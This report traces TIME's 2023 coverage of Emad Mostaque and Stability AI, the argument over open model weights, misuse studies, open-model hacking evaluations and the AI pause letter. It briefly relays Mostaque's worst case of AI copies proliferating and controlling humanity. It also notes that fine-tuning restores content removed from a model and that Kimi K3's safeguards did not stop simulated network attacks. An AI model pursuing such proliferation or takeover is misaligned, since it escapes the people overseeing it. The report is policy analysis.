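# How TIME covered Emad Mostaque and Stability AI in 2023, and what followed

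## What TIME published about Mostaque and Stability AI in 2023

Emad Mostaque is a former hedge fund manager who founded and ran Stability AI, the British artificial intelligence company best known for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. In January 2023, *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque* (Smith, 2023) presented him as a challenger to Microsoft and Google. He resigned in March 2024. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) described a staff exodus and a revolt by investors before his resignation.

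TIME wrote about Mostaque and Stability AI several times in 2023, mostly in passing. In June it put Stability AI on its yearly list of the 100 most influential companies, with a one-paragraph entry quoting him. On 7 September it published the TIME100 AI, its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Mostaque is not on that list, and TIME has never published a TIME100 AI profile of him.

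TIME also published two smaller items. On 29 March it reported on an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. It named Mostaque among the signatories but warned that it could not verify every signature. TIME (2023) also included Stable Audio, a Stability product, in the AI category of its best inventions of the year. According to Stability AI's *Stable Audio Named One of TIME’s Best Inventions of 2023*, the product makes music from a written description and a chosen length.

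### Stable Diffusion and open models

To build this kind of image generator, engineers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and adjust the program until it can remove the noise. This produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. When a user types a prompt, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the words, until a picture is left.

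An open model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence with some conditions, and then run and alter on a suitable computer. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or shut the service down. The developer of an open model has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded. Much of the argument about Stability AI concerns this difference, because Stable Diffusion was an open model from its release in August 2022.

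### The September list

Mostaque is not on TIME's list *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). The list names 100 people in 97 entries, three of which are pairs: Dario and Daniela Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, the brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani of Wadhwani AI, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reprinted the names under TIME's four headings, but its version has 96 entries because it omits Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, whom TIME placed among the "Leaders". With Huang included, there are 24 Leaders, 23 Innovators, 26 Shapers and 24 Thinkers, which matches TIME's total of 97.

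According to Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, the magazine's editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, narrowed down hundreds of nominations, and then interviewed nearly everyone who remained. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said they wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were wrestling with the ethics of AI, and innovators applying it to social problems. In its press release, TIME (2023) said that the people it asked for names included industry leaders, and that the list had 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders.

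The list included many people in Mostaque's line of work. But neither Jacobs nor the press release explained why any particular person was left out, so any explanation of Mostaque's absence would be a guess.

### The June entry, claim by claim

TIME published its companies list on 21 June 2023. According to TIME (2023), its editors sought nominations across industries, polled the magazine's contributors and outside experts, and then judged each company on factors including impact, innovation, ambition and success. More than a dozen companies made the list for their work in AI, up from five the year before. Stability said its category was "biggest disruptors".

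TIME's *Stability AI* is five sentences long, a little over a hundred words, and there is a surprising amount in it to check.

TIME's statement that Stability AI "helped train" Stable Diffusion gives the company only part of the credit, which agrees with the company's own account. In *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* (2023), Stability AI wrote that it "co-released" the model on 22 August 2022 with researchers from LMU Munich, a German university, and Runway, a New York startup, and that three people then on its staff, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, had led the original release as academics. Ben Brooks, who testified for Stability AI before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, said that the company "took over the exclusive development" of the model in 2022 (Brooks, 2023). The two statements are compatible if the first version was a joint effort and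 Stability developed the later ones alone. How much credit Stability could claim for the first version was already disputed, and TIME did not take a side.

The editors also wrote that Stable Diffusion changed the world's understanding of what AI could do, which is the kind of judgement expected in a list of influential companies. As evidence for it, Stability cited its own figure of more than 10 million users within two months.

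TIME then mentioned the copyright lawsuits over training on "data (and art) pulled from the internet". It named no plaintiff and took no side. Three artists had sued Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, and the picture agency Getty Images had brought its own case. By June, the courts had not yet decided whether training a model this way broke the law.

The most checkable claim is about Apple's App Store, and TIME attributes it to Stability AI with the words "the company says". The claim is that within a month of launching Stable Diffusion 2.0, "it powered four of ...". Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, so that month ran into December, when a fashion for AI portraits was at its height.

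Reports from those weeks support much of this. Lensa, the app at the top of the charts, turned selfies into painted avatars using Stable Diffusion, according to 9to5Mac's *Prepare for a deluge of AI photo apps* (2022). *Avatars Gone Wild*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, put four such apps in the top ten, including Lensa. My Modern Met's *AI Image Generators Skyrocket to the Top of the U.S. App Charts* counted three, also including Lensa. Charts change daily, so both counts may be right.

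It is harder to say whether all four ran on Stable Diffusion. AIBY, whose rival to Lensa reached second place in the United States that December, has said that its app uses the model, so two of the four, including Lensa, are confirmed. AIBY released the app in September 2022, two months before Stable Diffusion 2.0, so the app must have started on an earlier version. TIME's "it" could mean the new version, the model in general or the company, but the claim is much easier to believe if it means the model in general.

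Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures how widely people used the model and is weak evidence about Stability's business. App makers could download the weights for free, so four hit apps might have brought the company a lot of attention but hardly any money.

The last sentence of the entry contains a warning about Mostaque and his claim that Stability's "true open-source approach" creates "a path for breakthroughs". The breakthroughs are a prediction, but whether the approach is truly open source depends on the definition. Programmers commonly reserve the term for software that anyone may use for any purpose, and Stable Diffusion's licence does not go that far. In a later statement to the Senate, Brooks noted that the licence prohibits a range of unlawful or misleading uses, and explained that by "open" the company meant any model with publicly available parameters (weights). Stable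 Diffusion meets that looser standard, but calling it "true" open source is wrong under the stricter one.

TIME warned that Mostaque was "reportedly prone to making exaggerated claims about his company", but did not name the journalists who had reported this. The most likely source is an investigation of his claims that Forbes had published earlier that month.

Two neighbouring entries on the same list quote chief executives without such a remark. *Hugging Face* (Perrigo, 2023), about a company that hosts open models for others to download, states as fact that people had uploaded 100,000 new models in six months, and it quotes the chief executive, Clément Delangue, without commenting on his reliability. TIME's (2023) entry on Runway attributes a figure of millions of users to the company, just as TIME did with Stability's App Store figure, and then quotes the chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela,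 also without a warning. Two entries out of a hundred are a small sample, but the editors could have printed Mostaque's quotation without a warning too, and they chose to put a caution in front of it.

### The same subjects in September

The TIME100 AI list covered much of the ground that Stability AI stood on, through other people.

TIME discussed openness in its September interview with Delangue. In June, Perrigo had presented the open-source community as a rival that was overtaking Google and its competitors, and had raised no dangers. In introducing the September interview, TIME wrote that open-source AI could be a "double-edged sword" because it might give powerful capabilities to people who would abuse them. The interviewer then asked Delangue about the argument that spreading advanced AI widely is dangerous and that a few big developers are easier to control closely.

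Delangue countered that the biggest risk is power and understanding being concentrated among a few, particularly profit-seeking companies. He said wider access creates "counterpowers" and also helps governments, because regulators cannot regulate a technology they cannot see into or understand.

This is a serious case against leaving AI to a few firms, but it leaves part of the worry unanswered. Even a regulator who fully understands a model cannot take it back from someone who has downloaded it and means harm. Delangue came closer to addressing this problem when he described how Hugging Face lets developers share a model with a chosen group, for instance for research only. That restriction is a real safeguard because it makes the model less open.

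Nobody asked Mostaque this question in the June entry, where the objections concerned copyright and his reliability. TIME did not mention that people might misuse a model that no one can withdraw once it is released, though Stable Diffusion was about as clear an example as its editors could have found.

Chow (2023) returned to the copyright dispute in *Kelly McKernan*, a profile of an artist suing Stability AI. McKernan, who is nonbinary, had begun to see images on Twitter that looked like their work but were not. People around the world were typing McKernan's name into Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to get pictures in the same dreamy, science-fiction style. McKernan had been getting several jobs a month making book covers and album art, but those jobs were becoming scarce. In January 2023, McKernan joined Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz in a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney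 and the art-sharing site DeviantArt.

Chow was sympathetic, but also reported that one judge had already doubted whether the case had merit. The profile's figure of more than 11,000 images in McKernan's style comes from Midjourney's server on the chat service Discord, so it is evidence about Midjourney's users. Chow gave no such count for Stable Diffusion. He also wrote that Getty had sued "Stable Diffusion", when the defendant was Stability AI, a mistake which suggests that the model's name had become better known than the company's.

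Valenzuela has the closest tie of anyone on the list to Stable Diffusion's origins, since researchers from his company, Runway, took part in the first release. TIME's *Cristóbal Valenzuela* mentions neither Stable Diffusion nor Stability AI. It focuses on video and covers the striking actors in Hollywood, the more than $200 million that Runway had raised, Valenzuela's concession that many creative jobs will disappear, and his hope that cheaper tools will let more people make films. Runway's entry in June also left out the company's part in the release. Both pieces covered what Runway sold in 2023, which by then was video tools.

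The September list includes a defender of open models, an artist suing Stability AI and the head of a company that helped release Stable Diffusion, but nobody from Stability AI. It also includes nobody from Midjourney or DeviantArt, the other two companies in McKernan's suit.

The June paragraph is therefore the closest thing to a portrait of Mostaque in TIME's lists that year. It is good evidence that the editors then considered his company important enough to include but would not vouch for his word. But it is weak evidence on whether four of the top ten apps ran on Stable Diffusion or whether Mostaque exaggerated, because TIME attributed both points to other people and the paragraph was only five sentences long.

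## Mostaque's case for open models in his policy statements

Mostaque made his fullest argument for open models in a letter of 13 May 2023 to US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He attached a thirteen-page policy paper, which Stability AI (2023) also published. He mentioned that he had signed the pause letter, but spent most of the document defending openness.

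Mostaque argued that AI models will become the backbone of the digital economy, so it matters a great deal who can examine them and who controls them. He concluded that open models and open training data would foster competition, help the United States keep its strategic lead, and make AI safer because outsiders could check it. Delangue made a similar case to TIME that September.

### Safety through transparency

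Anyone who has a model's weights can test it as often as they like, look for faults and try fixes. The developer of a closed model may not disclose how it works, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the risks. Mostaque gave the example of a bank, which must audit the software it relies on and cannot expose its customers' data to another company. The bank can audit an open model, and train it further, itself.

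Researchers have used Stable Diffusion in this way. *Safe Latent Diffusion* analysed the model's tendency to produce inappropriate images and proposed a way to reduce it.

Mostaque compared open models to Linux, the open operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read Linux line by line, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading a billion weights, and Mostaque acknowledged in his own paper that a model's outputs can be hard to explain. Weights also reveal little about what a model learned from. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out that a developer can publish them and still leave the data and the model's history opaque. Mostaque also asked for open datasets, which would at least partly address this problem.

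The harder problem is that a fix only helps if users choose to install it. A bank that learns of a fault in its model will do so, but someone who wants to make the pictures the developer tried to prevent will ignore the fix and can remove any existing safeguards. In the letter, Mostaque said little about such people beyond listing Stability's filters and licence terms.

Brooks was franker in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He separated two meanings of safety, whether a product works as it should and whether people can misuse it, and acknowledged that open models "pose unique challenges" for the second. He described four layers of defence: making a model safer before release, filtering requests and results on a hosted service, enforcing the law against people who misuse the model, and using AI to detect harmful material as it spreads.

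Filters on a hosted service do not affect downloaded copies of a model, and laws and detection mostly take effect after harm has begun. Preventing harm from an open model therefore depends heavily on what the developer does before release.

### What Stability took out of version 2.0

Before releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, Stability tried to make the model safer by removing adult images from its training data. It used a detector from LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the data, to score how likely each image was to be unsafe. The model card hosted by Microsoft gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it conservative, meaning that Stability removed even images the detector rated as fairly unlikely to be unsafe.

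Mostaque defended removing NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2 as a way to prevent images of child abuse. He told users on Discord that an open model could include children or pornography but not both, because a model that can draw both can combine them, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users called the removal censorship, and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

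Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating named artists and celebrities. Stability had replaced the component that links words to pictures, and the new one was trained on data with far fewer of those names. Mostaque said the company had not filtered the artists out. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

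The adult filter also removed many harmless photographs, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, Stability loosened the filter. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new setting still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

Mostaque's reply to the critics shows how limited the safeguard was. He told them they could restore the adult content by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on pictures they chose. He explained that it is hard to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it. Creative Bloq quoted a user who told others not to panic because they would soon be able to generate naked celebrities.

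Users could also keep the old version. In December 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that an earlier Stable Diffusion was still the most popular model for making explicit images. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, because so many people had it on their own machines. Stability replied that it had not released that version. Mostaque had drawn a similar distinction in his letter, promising filtered training data only for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

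That version was 1.5, which Runway had released. Runway took it off Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Even that had little effect. Some months later, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people were downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, so somebody must have put it back.

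### Two studies of misuse

Until late 2023, researchers who study abuse thought that image models produced abuse images only by combining what they had learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Mostaque's filter was meant to remove that danger. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) found that some of the training data was itself child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

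Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.8 billion images and captions. Stability and its partners had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. He mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. He then searched for pictures similar to the matches and used classifiers to find further candidates. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material themselves, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

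The researchers found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse and validated 1,008 of them. They called the validated number "a significant undercount" because they had checked only about 32 million entries, well under one per cent of the index, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Thiel thought the images had probably made the models better at producing abuse material, but a count of training images cannot measure how much better.

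The study supports both sides of the debate about openness. Three points favour Mostaque's argument for open data. Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public. OpenAI said that it did not use LAION's data and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors, but outsiders could not verify this. Fortune (2023) noted that Thiel had scanned only LAION's index, so other datasets may have the same problem without anyone knowing.

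The aftermath favours his critics. LAION withdrew its index immediately, and eight months later published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. Nobody could withdraw or clean the models people had already downloaded. Google had avoided this problem in 2022 by deciding not to release its image generator Imagen after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the LAION data used to train it.

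Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford counted models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they collected all 34,439 models whose makers had tagged them "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

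Four-fifths of these models used low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. The user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that adapts the model to a new subject. Twenty photographs, about fifteen minutes and a good consumer graphics card can be enough.

The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. About 2,080 were made to depict real people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Real people were the subject of 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants, so by then much of the problem had moved to another company's model.

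This bears more directly on openness than Thiel's count does, because making such an add-on at home requires the weights. Where people share such models also matters. Among the Stable Diffusion variants, Hawkins and colleagues found 799 deepfake models on Civitai and only 11 on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid depicting people without their consent. Some of the gap comes from sampling, since on Civitai they looked only at low-rank add-ons, the type most often used for deepfakes. The gap still suggests that websites can make misuse less convenient even when the developer no longer controls the model.

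The study is limited because the researchers, for ethical reasons, generated no images and had to infer each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and the count leaves out models shared privately. The researchers also had no comparable count for closed models. Brooks had asked policymakers to weigh the "incremental risk" of openness, the harm it adds to what people could do anyway, and neither study measures that. But it is hard to believe that the added harm is small when someone can make an add-on in fifteen minutes.

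### Competition

Mostaque also argued that open models help competition. Training a large model is expensive, and if only a few firms can afford it, everyone else has to buy from them. An open model lets a small company build on someone else's work instead. He pointed to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the machine learning tools that Facebook and Google gave away, and to Android, the open operating system on 72 per cent of the world's smartphones.

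In 2023 this was mostly a hope, at least for language models. SemiAnalysis later combined four tests from that period into a single score, on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and Llama 2, Meta's open model, got 39.9.

Open models now trail closed models by much less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

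*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten months behind when they were private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

Even a gap of ten months is small enough to put pressure on prices. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that costs fall very sharply once an open model can do a given task, and counts only four substantial providers of closed models but far more providers of open ones. It adds that the best closed models are continually put to more valuable work, so the open ones never quite catch up. Mostaque's claim about competition has held up better than his other two.

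### American leadership

His claim about American leadership has held up worst. He wrote that Linux runs on US Navy submarines and destroyers and in the flight controls of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. He argued that open models would likewise help ensure that American companies built critical AI systems around American values.

Those examples show that Americans benefit from open software, but other countries can download it too. The argument was also odd coming from the head of a British company whose best-known model came from European university research.

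By December 2026 the best open models were Chinese. On Raschka's measure, Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind the closed models, nearly twice as far as Kimi. A defender of Mostaque could say this proves his point, because American firms kept their strongest models closed and Chinese firms supplied the open ones instead. That is a fair argument for releasing more American models, but the last three years give little reason to believe his claim to the senators that openness would ensure American leadership.

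### The rules he proposed, and where openness should stop

Mostaque did not ask the Senate to leave AI alone. He made five suggestions for it to consider:

- Cloud computing companies could report when customers use their services for very large training runs.
- Developers of highly capable models that met set criteria for serious risk could follow security guidelines.
- Makers of applications could have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, with stricter performance standards in fields such as medicine and law.
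- Social media platforms could adopt standards for labelling AI-made content.
- The government could pay for better testing, public computing power and a public model of its own.

Mostaque's suggestion about security guidelines is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. One of the main purposes of information security at an AI company is to keep outsiders from getting a model's weights, which is pointless if the company publishes them. If some models need that protection, they should not be open. Mostaque conceded that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", but he did not say how powerful, or whether Stability AI would stop releasing weights at that point.

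Brooks later said that existing AI should remain "presumptively open", and warned that compulsory audits or licences would burden small developers most. That position was easier to defend in 2023, when people worried mainly about the pictures and text open models could produce, than it is now that open models can also attack computer networks.

In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

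Open models lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the strongest open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. This lag gives defenders some time to find and fix security flaws with the better closed models before everyone has the weaker open ones.

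Moonshot tried to limit the danger much as Stability had in 2022. Before releasing K3.1 Pro that October, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the model's general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

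The filter made a modest difference. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the filter solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Moonshot kept its promise in the narrow sense, since the best closed models were still ahead and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. But the model it gave away still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

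## Why Mostaque signed the pause letter, and whether it fits his case for open models

Mostaque signed the pause letter less than two months before he asked the Senate to promote open models. TIME was right to be cautious about the signatures. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, people had signed as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and as Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. But Mostaque's signature was genuine, and he cited it in his letter to the senators.

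### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Mostaque therefore signed a letter he had not helped write.

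*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that same month. The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

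During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted governments to introduce new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, labels for AI-made content, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They said they were not asking for all AI development to stop.

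*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, Wired's report, pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone could verify a halt. The signatories also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run and limiting that.

### What Mostaque said about signing

Mostaque told Wired that the people making these systems had called them a possible existential threat and had no plan to remove the risk entirely. He said it was time to "put commercial priorities to the side and take a pause".

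On Twitter he was much less keen. Within hours of the letter's publication he wrote, "I don't think a six-month pause is the best idea", according to Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023). ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reproduced another post, in which he doubted that a pause would "do much" and said he had signed in the spirit of the letter because AI needed more transparency, coordination and better governance. He added that large models could be very dangerous without being sentient or as capable as people.

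The statement to Wired is hard to reconcile with the tweets, but it was common to sign this letter while only half agreeing with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* called the request a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported, and said people had signed to back one of the positions it combined. Mostaque's signature is good evidence that he was worried about powerful AI, but weak evidence that he wanted this particular pause.

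He described the worry more fully in May, in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg. *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that in the worst case AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", because a million copies could be replicating. He thought a milder outcome was more likely, in which the machines would find people "a bit boring" and say goodbye, as an AI does to its human companion in the film *Her*. He admitted that he could be wrong and wanted the public to discuss the issue. He also expected an event to shock governments into regulating AI soon, according to LBC's *Humans could be controlled by robots, AI firm's founder warns* (2023).

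His letter to the senators that same weekend was milder. He described the pause letter as a call for "greater caution in the development of powerful AI models", and none of his five suggestions was a pause. He also accurately called himself one of the few AI chief executives to have signed it. Fortune (2023) named another, Connor Leahy of the AI lab Conjecture. By 2026 Mostaque was telling interviewers he thought he had been the only one to sign, or the only one apart from Elon Musk, though Leahy's name is four places below his on the institute's list.

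Mostaque also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed him to less than the pause letter did, since it did not mention a pause or any other remedy. Two of OpenAI's co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, also signed the statement, whereas Vice had found nobody from OpenAI among the pause letter's signatories.

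### Which demands would have bound Stability AI

The pause itself would not have restricted Stability. Its first open language models, StableLM, were already out when Mostaque wrote to the Senate in May 2023. They had three billion and seven billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020. The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. To use as much computation as GPT-3, Stability would have had to train the larger StableLM on about 25 times as much text as GPT-3, and GPT-4 was more powerful than GPT-3.

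Stable Diffusion is harder to compare with GPT-4 because it makes pictures. But the institute said it was not asking anyone to withdraw products already on the market, and its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". A government moratorium with the same threshold would not have covered Stability either.

Some of the other measures would have applied to Stability, and Mostaque supported several of them. The company had reserved a very large pool of computing power with Amazon, so a system for tracking such pools would probably have covered it. Mostaque made a similar proposal to the senators, that cloud companies report very large training runs. He also favoured labels for AI-made content, and Stability was adding them to pictures from its own hosted service.

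Liability and compulsory audits would have been more of a burden to Stability, given the copyright lawsuits and the misuse of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque told the senators that existing liability law would apply to AI, but did not ask for more of it. Brooks later warned against compulsory audits. So on the measures most likely to hurt it, the company wanted less than its chief executive had signed up to.

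The signatories also wanted technology to track "model leaks", in which a model's weights get out against its developer's wishes. This demand bore directly on open models, because Stability gave up the same control when it deliberately published its weights.

### Openness for small models, caution for large ones

Mostaque could consistently want most models to be open and the most powerful ones to be held back. A model like StableLM was useful to a small business but far too weak to put human control of civilisation at risk, so publishing it did not undermine a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories had also complained of "black-box models" and asked for more transparent ones, which is close to what he was promising.

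His policy paper supports this reading. In it, Stability AI told the senators that it was building practical tools for everyday tasks, "not a quest for godlike intelligence", and that larger models might pose a greater risk of misuse and weaponisation. This is consistent with his concession that extremely powerful models might need extra safeguards.

He made the same choice more plainly in 2026, in a debate with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had also signed the pause letter. In The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, the host asked whether he would press a button to permanently stop all training of the most advanced models or one to release the weights of every such model to the public. Mostaque said he would "definitely" stop the training. His answer came three years after the letter and the choice was hypothetical, but it is the clearest evidence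 that he puts caution first when he has to choose.

But the threshold moves. Mostaque did not define his own, and open models have already passed GPT-4. He acknowledged in the same debate that today's leading models need less computation than a 10^27-operation limit people had discussed years earlier. He also expected open models to catch up if the leaders stopped. A permanent pause would then leave everyone with open copies of the systems that had worried him enough to press the button.

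### Why published weights make a pause harder

A pause depends on knowing who could build a dangerous system and being able to stop them. In 2023 this was at least conceivable, because training a model like GPT-4 from scratch took so much computing power that only a few companies could do it. Once a developer publishes the weights of a strong model, other people can improve it for a small fraction of the original cost. Enforcing a pause would then mean monitoring thousands of people, most of them unknown, instead of a few data centres.

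Mostaque has since made much of this argument himself. In Shapira's 2026 interview, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he said that a nuclear weapon requires a whole supply chain, whereas an advanced AI model is "a file that you can just take and copy". When Yampolskiy objected that sharing a powerful and uncontrolled system widely would make everyone less safe, Mostaque replied, "I would agree with that, actually". The worst case he had described to the BBC in 2023 also began with AI proliferating, and publishing a model's weights makes proliferation easier.

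Narayanan, a Princeton researcher and defender of outside scrutiny whom TIME later put on its September list, wrote on Twitter that the letter's exaggerations would probably lead companies to lock down their models even more, making the risks harder to address. Mostaque had signed the letter, but he was asking senators to support open models.

Mostaque has two replies. One is that keeping weights private may not keep them safe. He told Shapira that security at the leading labs was so poor that one should assume North Korea, China and Russia already had their weights, though he gave no evidence for this. The other is that defenders need open models too. He told Yampolskiy that Hugging Face had used GLM, a Chinese open model, to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because the best closed models restrict work on cyberattacks. That is a good reason to let trusted defenders use capable models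 without such restrictions, but it does not require giving the same models to attackers.

The conflict between supporting open models and supporting a pause was mostly theoretical in 2023, because nobody could have turned StableLM into a rival to GPT-4. It has become a practical problem as open models have improved. A person can still support both, but only by naming a level of capability at which developers should stop releasing models openly.

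### Whether the pause suited a company that was behind

A cynic would point out that the pause would have stopped Stability's rivals and left Stability free to carry on. Stability was entering the market for language models, where OpenAI was far ahead, and Mostaque was presenting his company as the truly open alternative. Mollman reported in May that Stability was trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion, four times the previous October's, and had released a new text-to-animation tool that week. Stability was not putting its commercial priorities aside, although the letter did not ask companies like it to stop.

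All of this is an inference about motive. Mostaque had something to gain, but no document or colleague's account has shown that he signed for that reason. Even the gain was doubtful, because the institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up, and OpenAI told Wired that it was not training GPT-5 at the time. Mostaque also told the public within hours that the pause was not the best idea, which would be odd if he wanted to hold OpenAI back.

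Musk fits the cynic's theory better, since he signed the letter and then founded his own AI company. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a kinder explanation in an article that AIPressRoom republished. He thought Musk did want a pause but felt he had to compete as long as there wasn't one.

Mostaque later gave a more personal explanation. "First of all, I needed a break," he told Shapira, then added that there had been no public discussion of the risks. He may well have wanted everyone, including his competitors, to slow down because he was exhausted, and he may also have been sincerely frightened. The evidence does not show which of these motives led him to sign, and he probably had more than one.

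### What became of the pause

None of the leading companies paused. Tegmark thought no company could do so alone, because it would lose to its competitors and its chief executive would be replaced by someone who wanted to continue. In his view, only governments could make them all stop. By the end of the six months, more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute called for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

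The idea of a pause returned in 2026 in more careful forms. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wanted to slow research, make the labs more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. Later that month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) reported that these tools should be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, which the 2023 signatories had left open.

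Mostaque, who now runs the company Intelligent Internet, has become more frightened of AI and less hopeful that its development can be paused. In *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), an interview from July, he put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, "a coin toss". He told Shapira that an international treaty allowing for a pause would be valuable but was "probably too late", because governments were racing one another and none would agree to stop. In the debate with Yampolskiy, however, he thought that governments could still regulate the very largest training runs, and suggested asking investors to stop paying for them.

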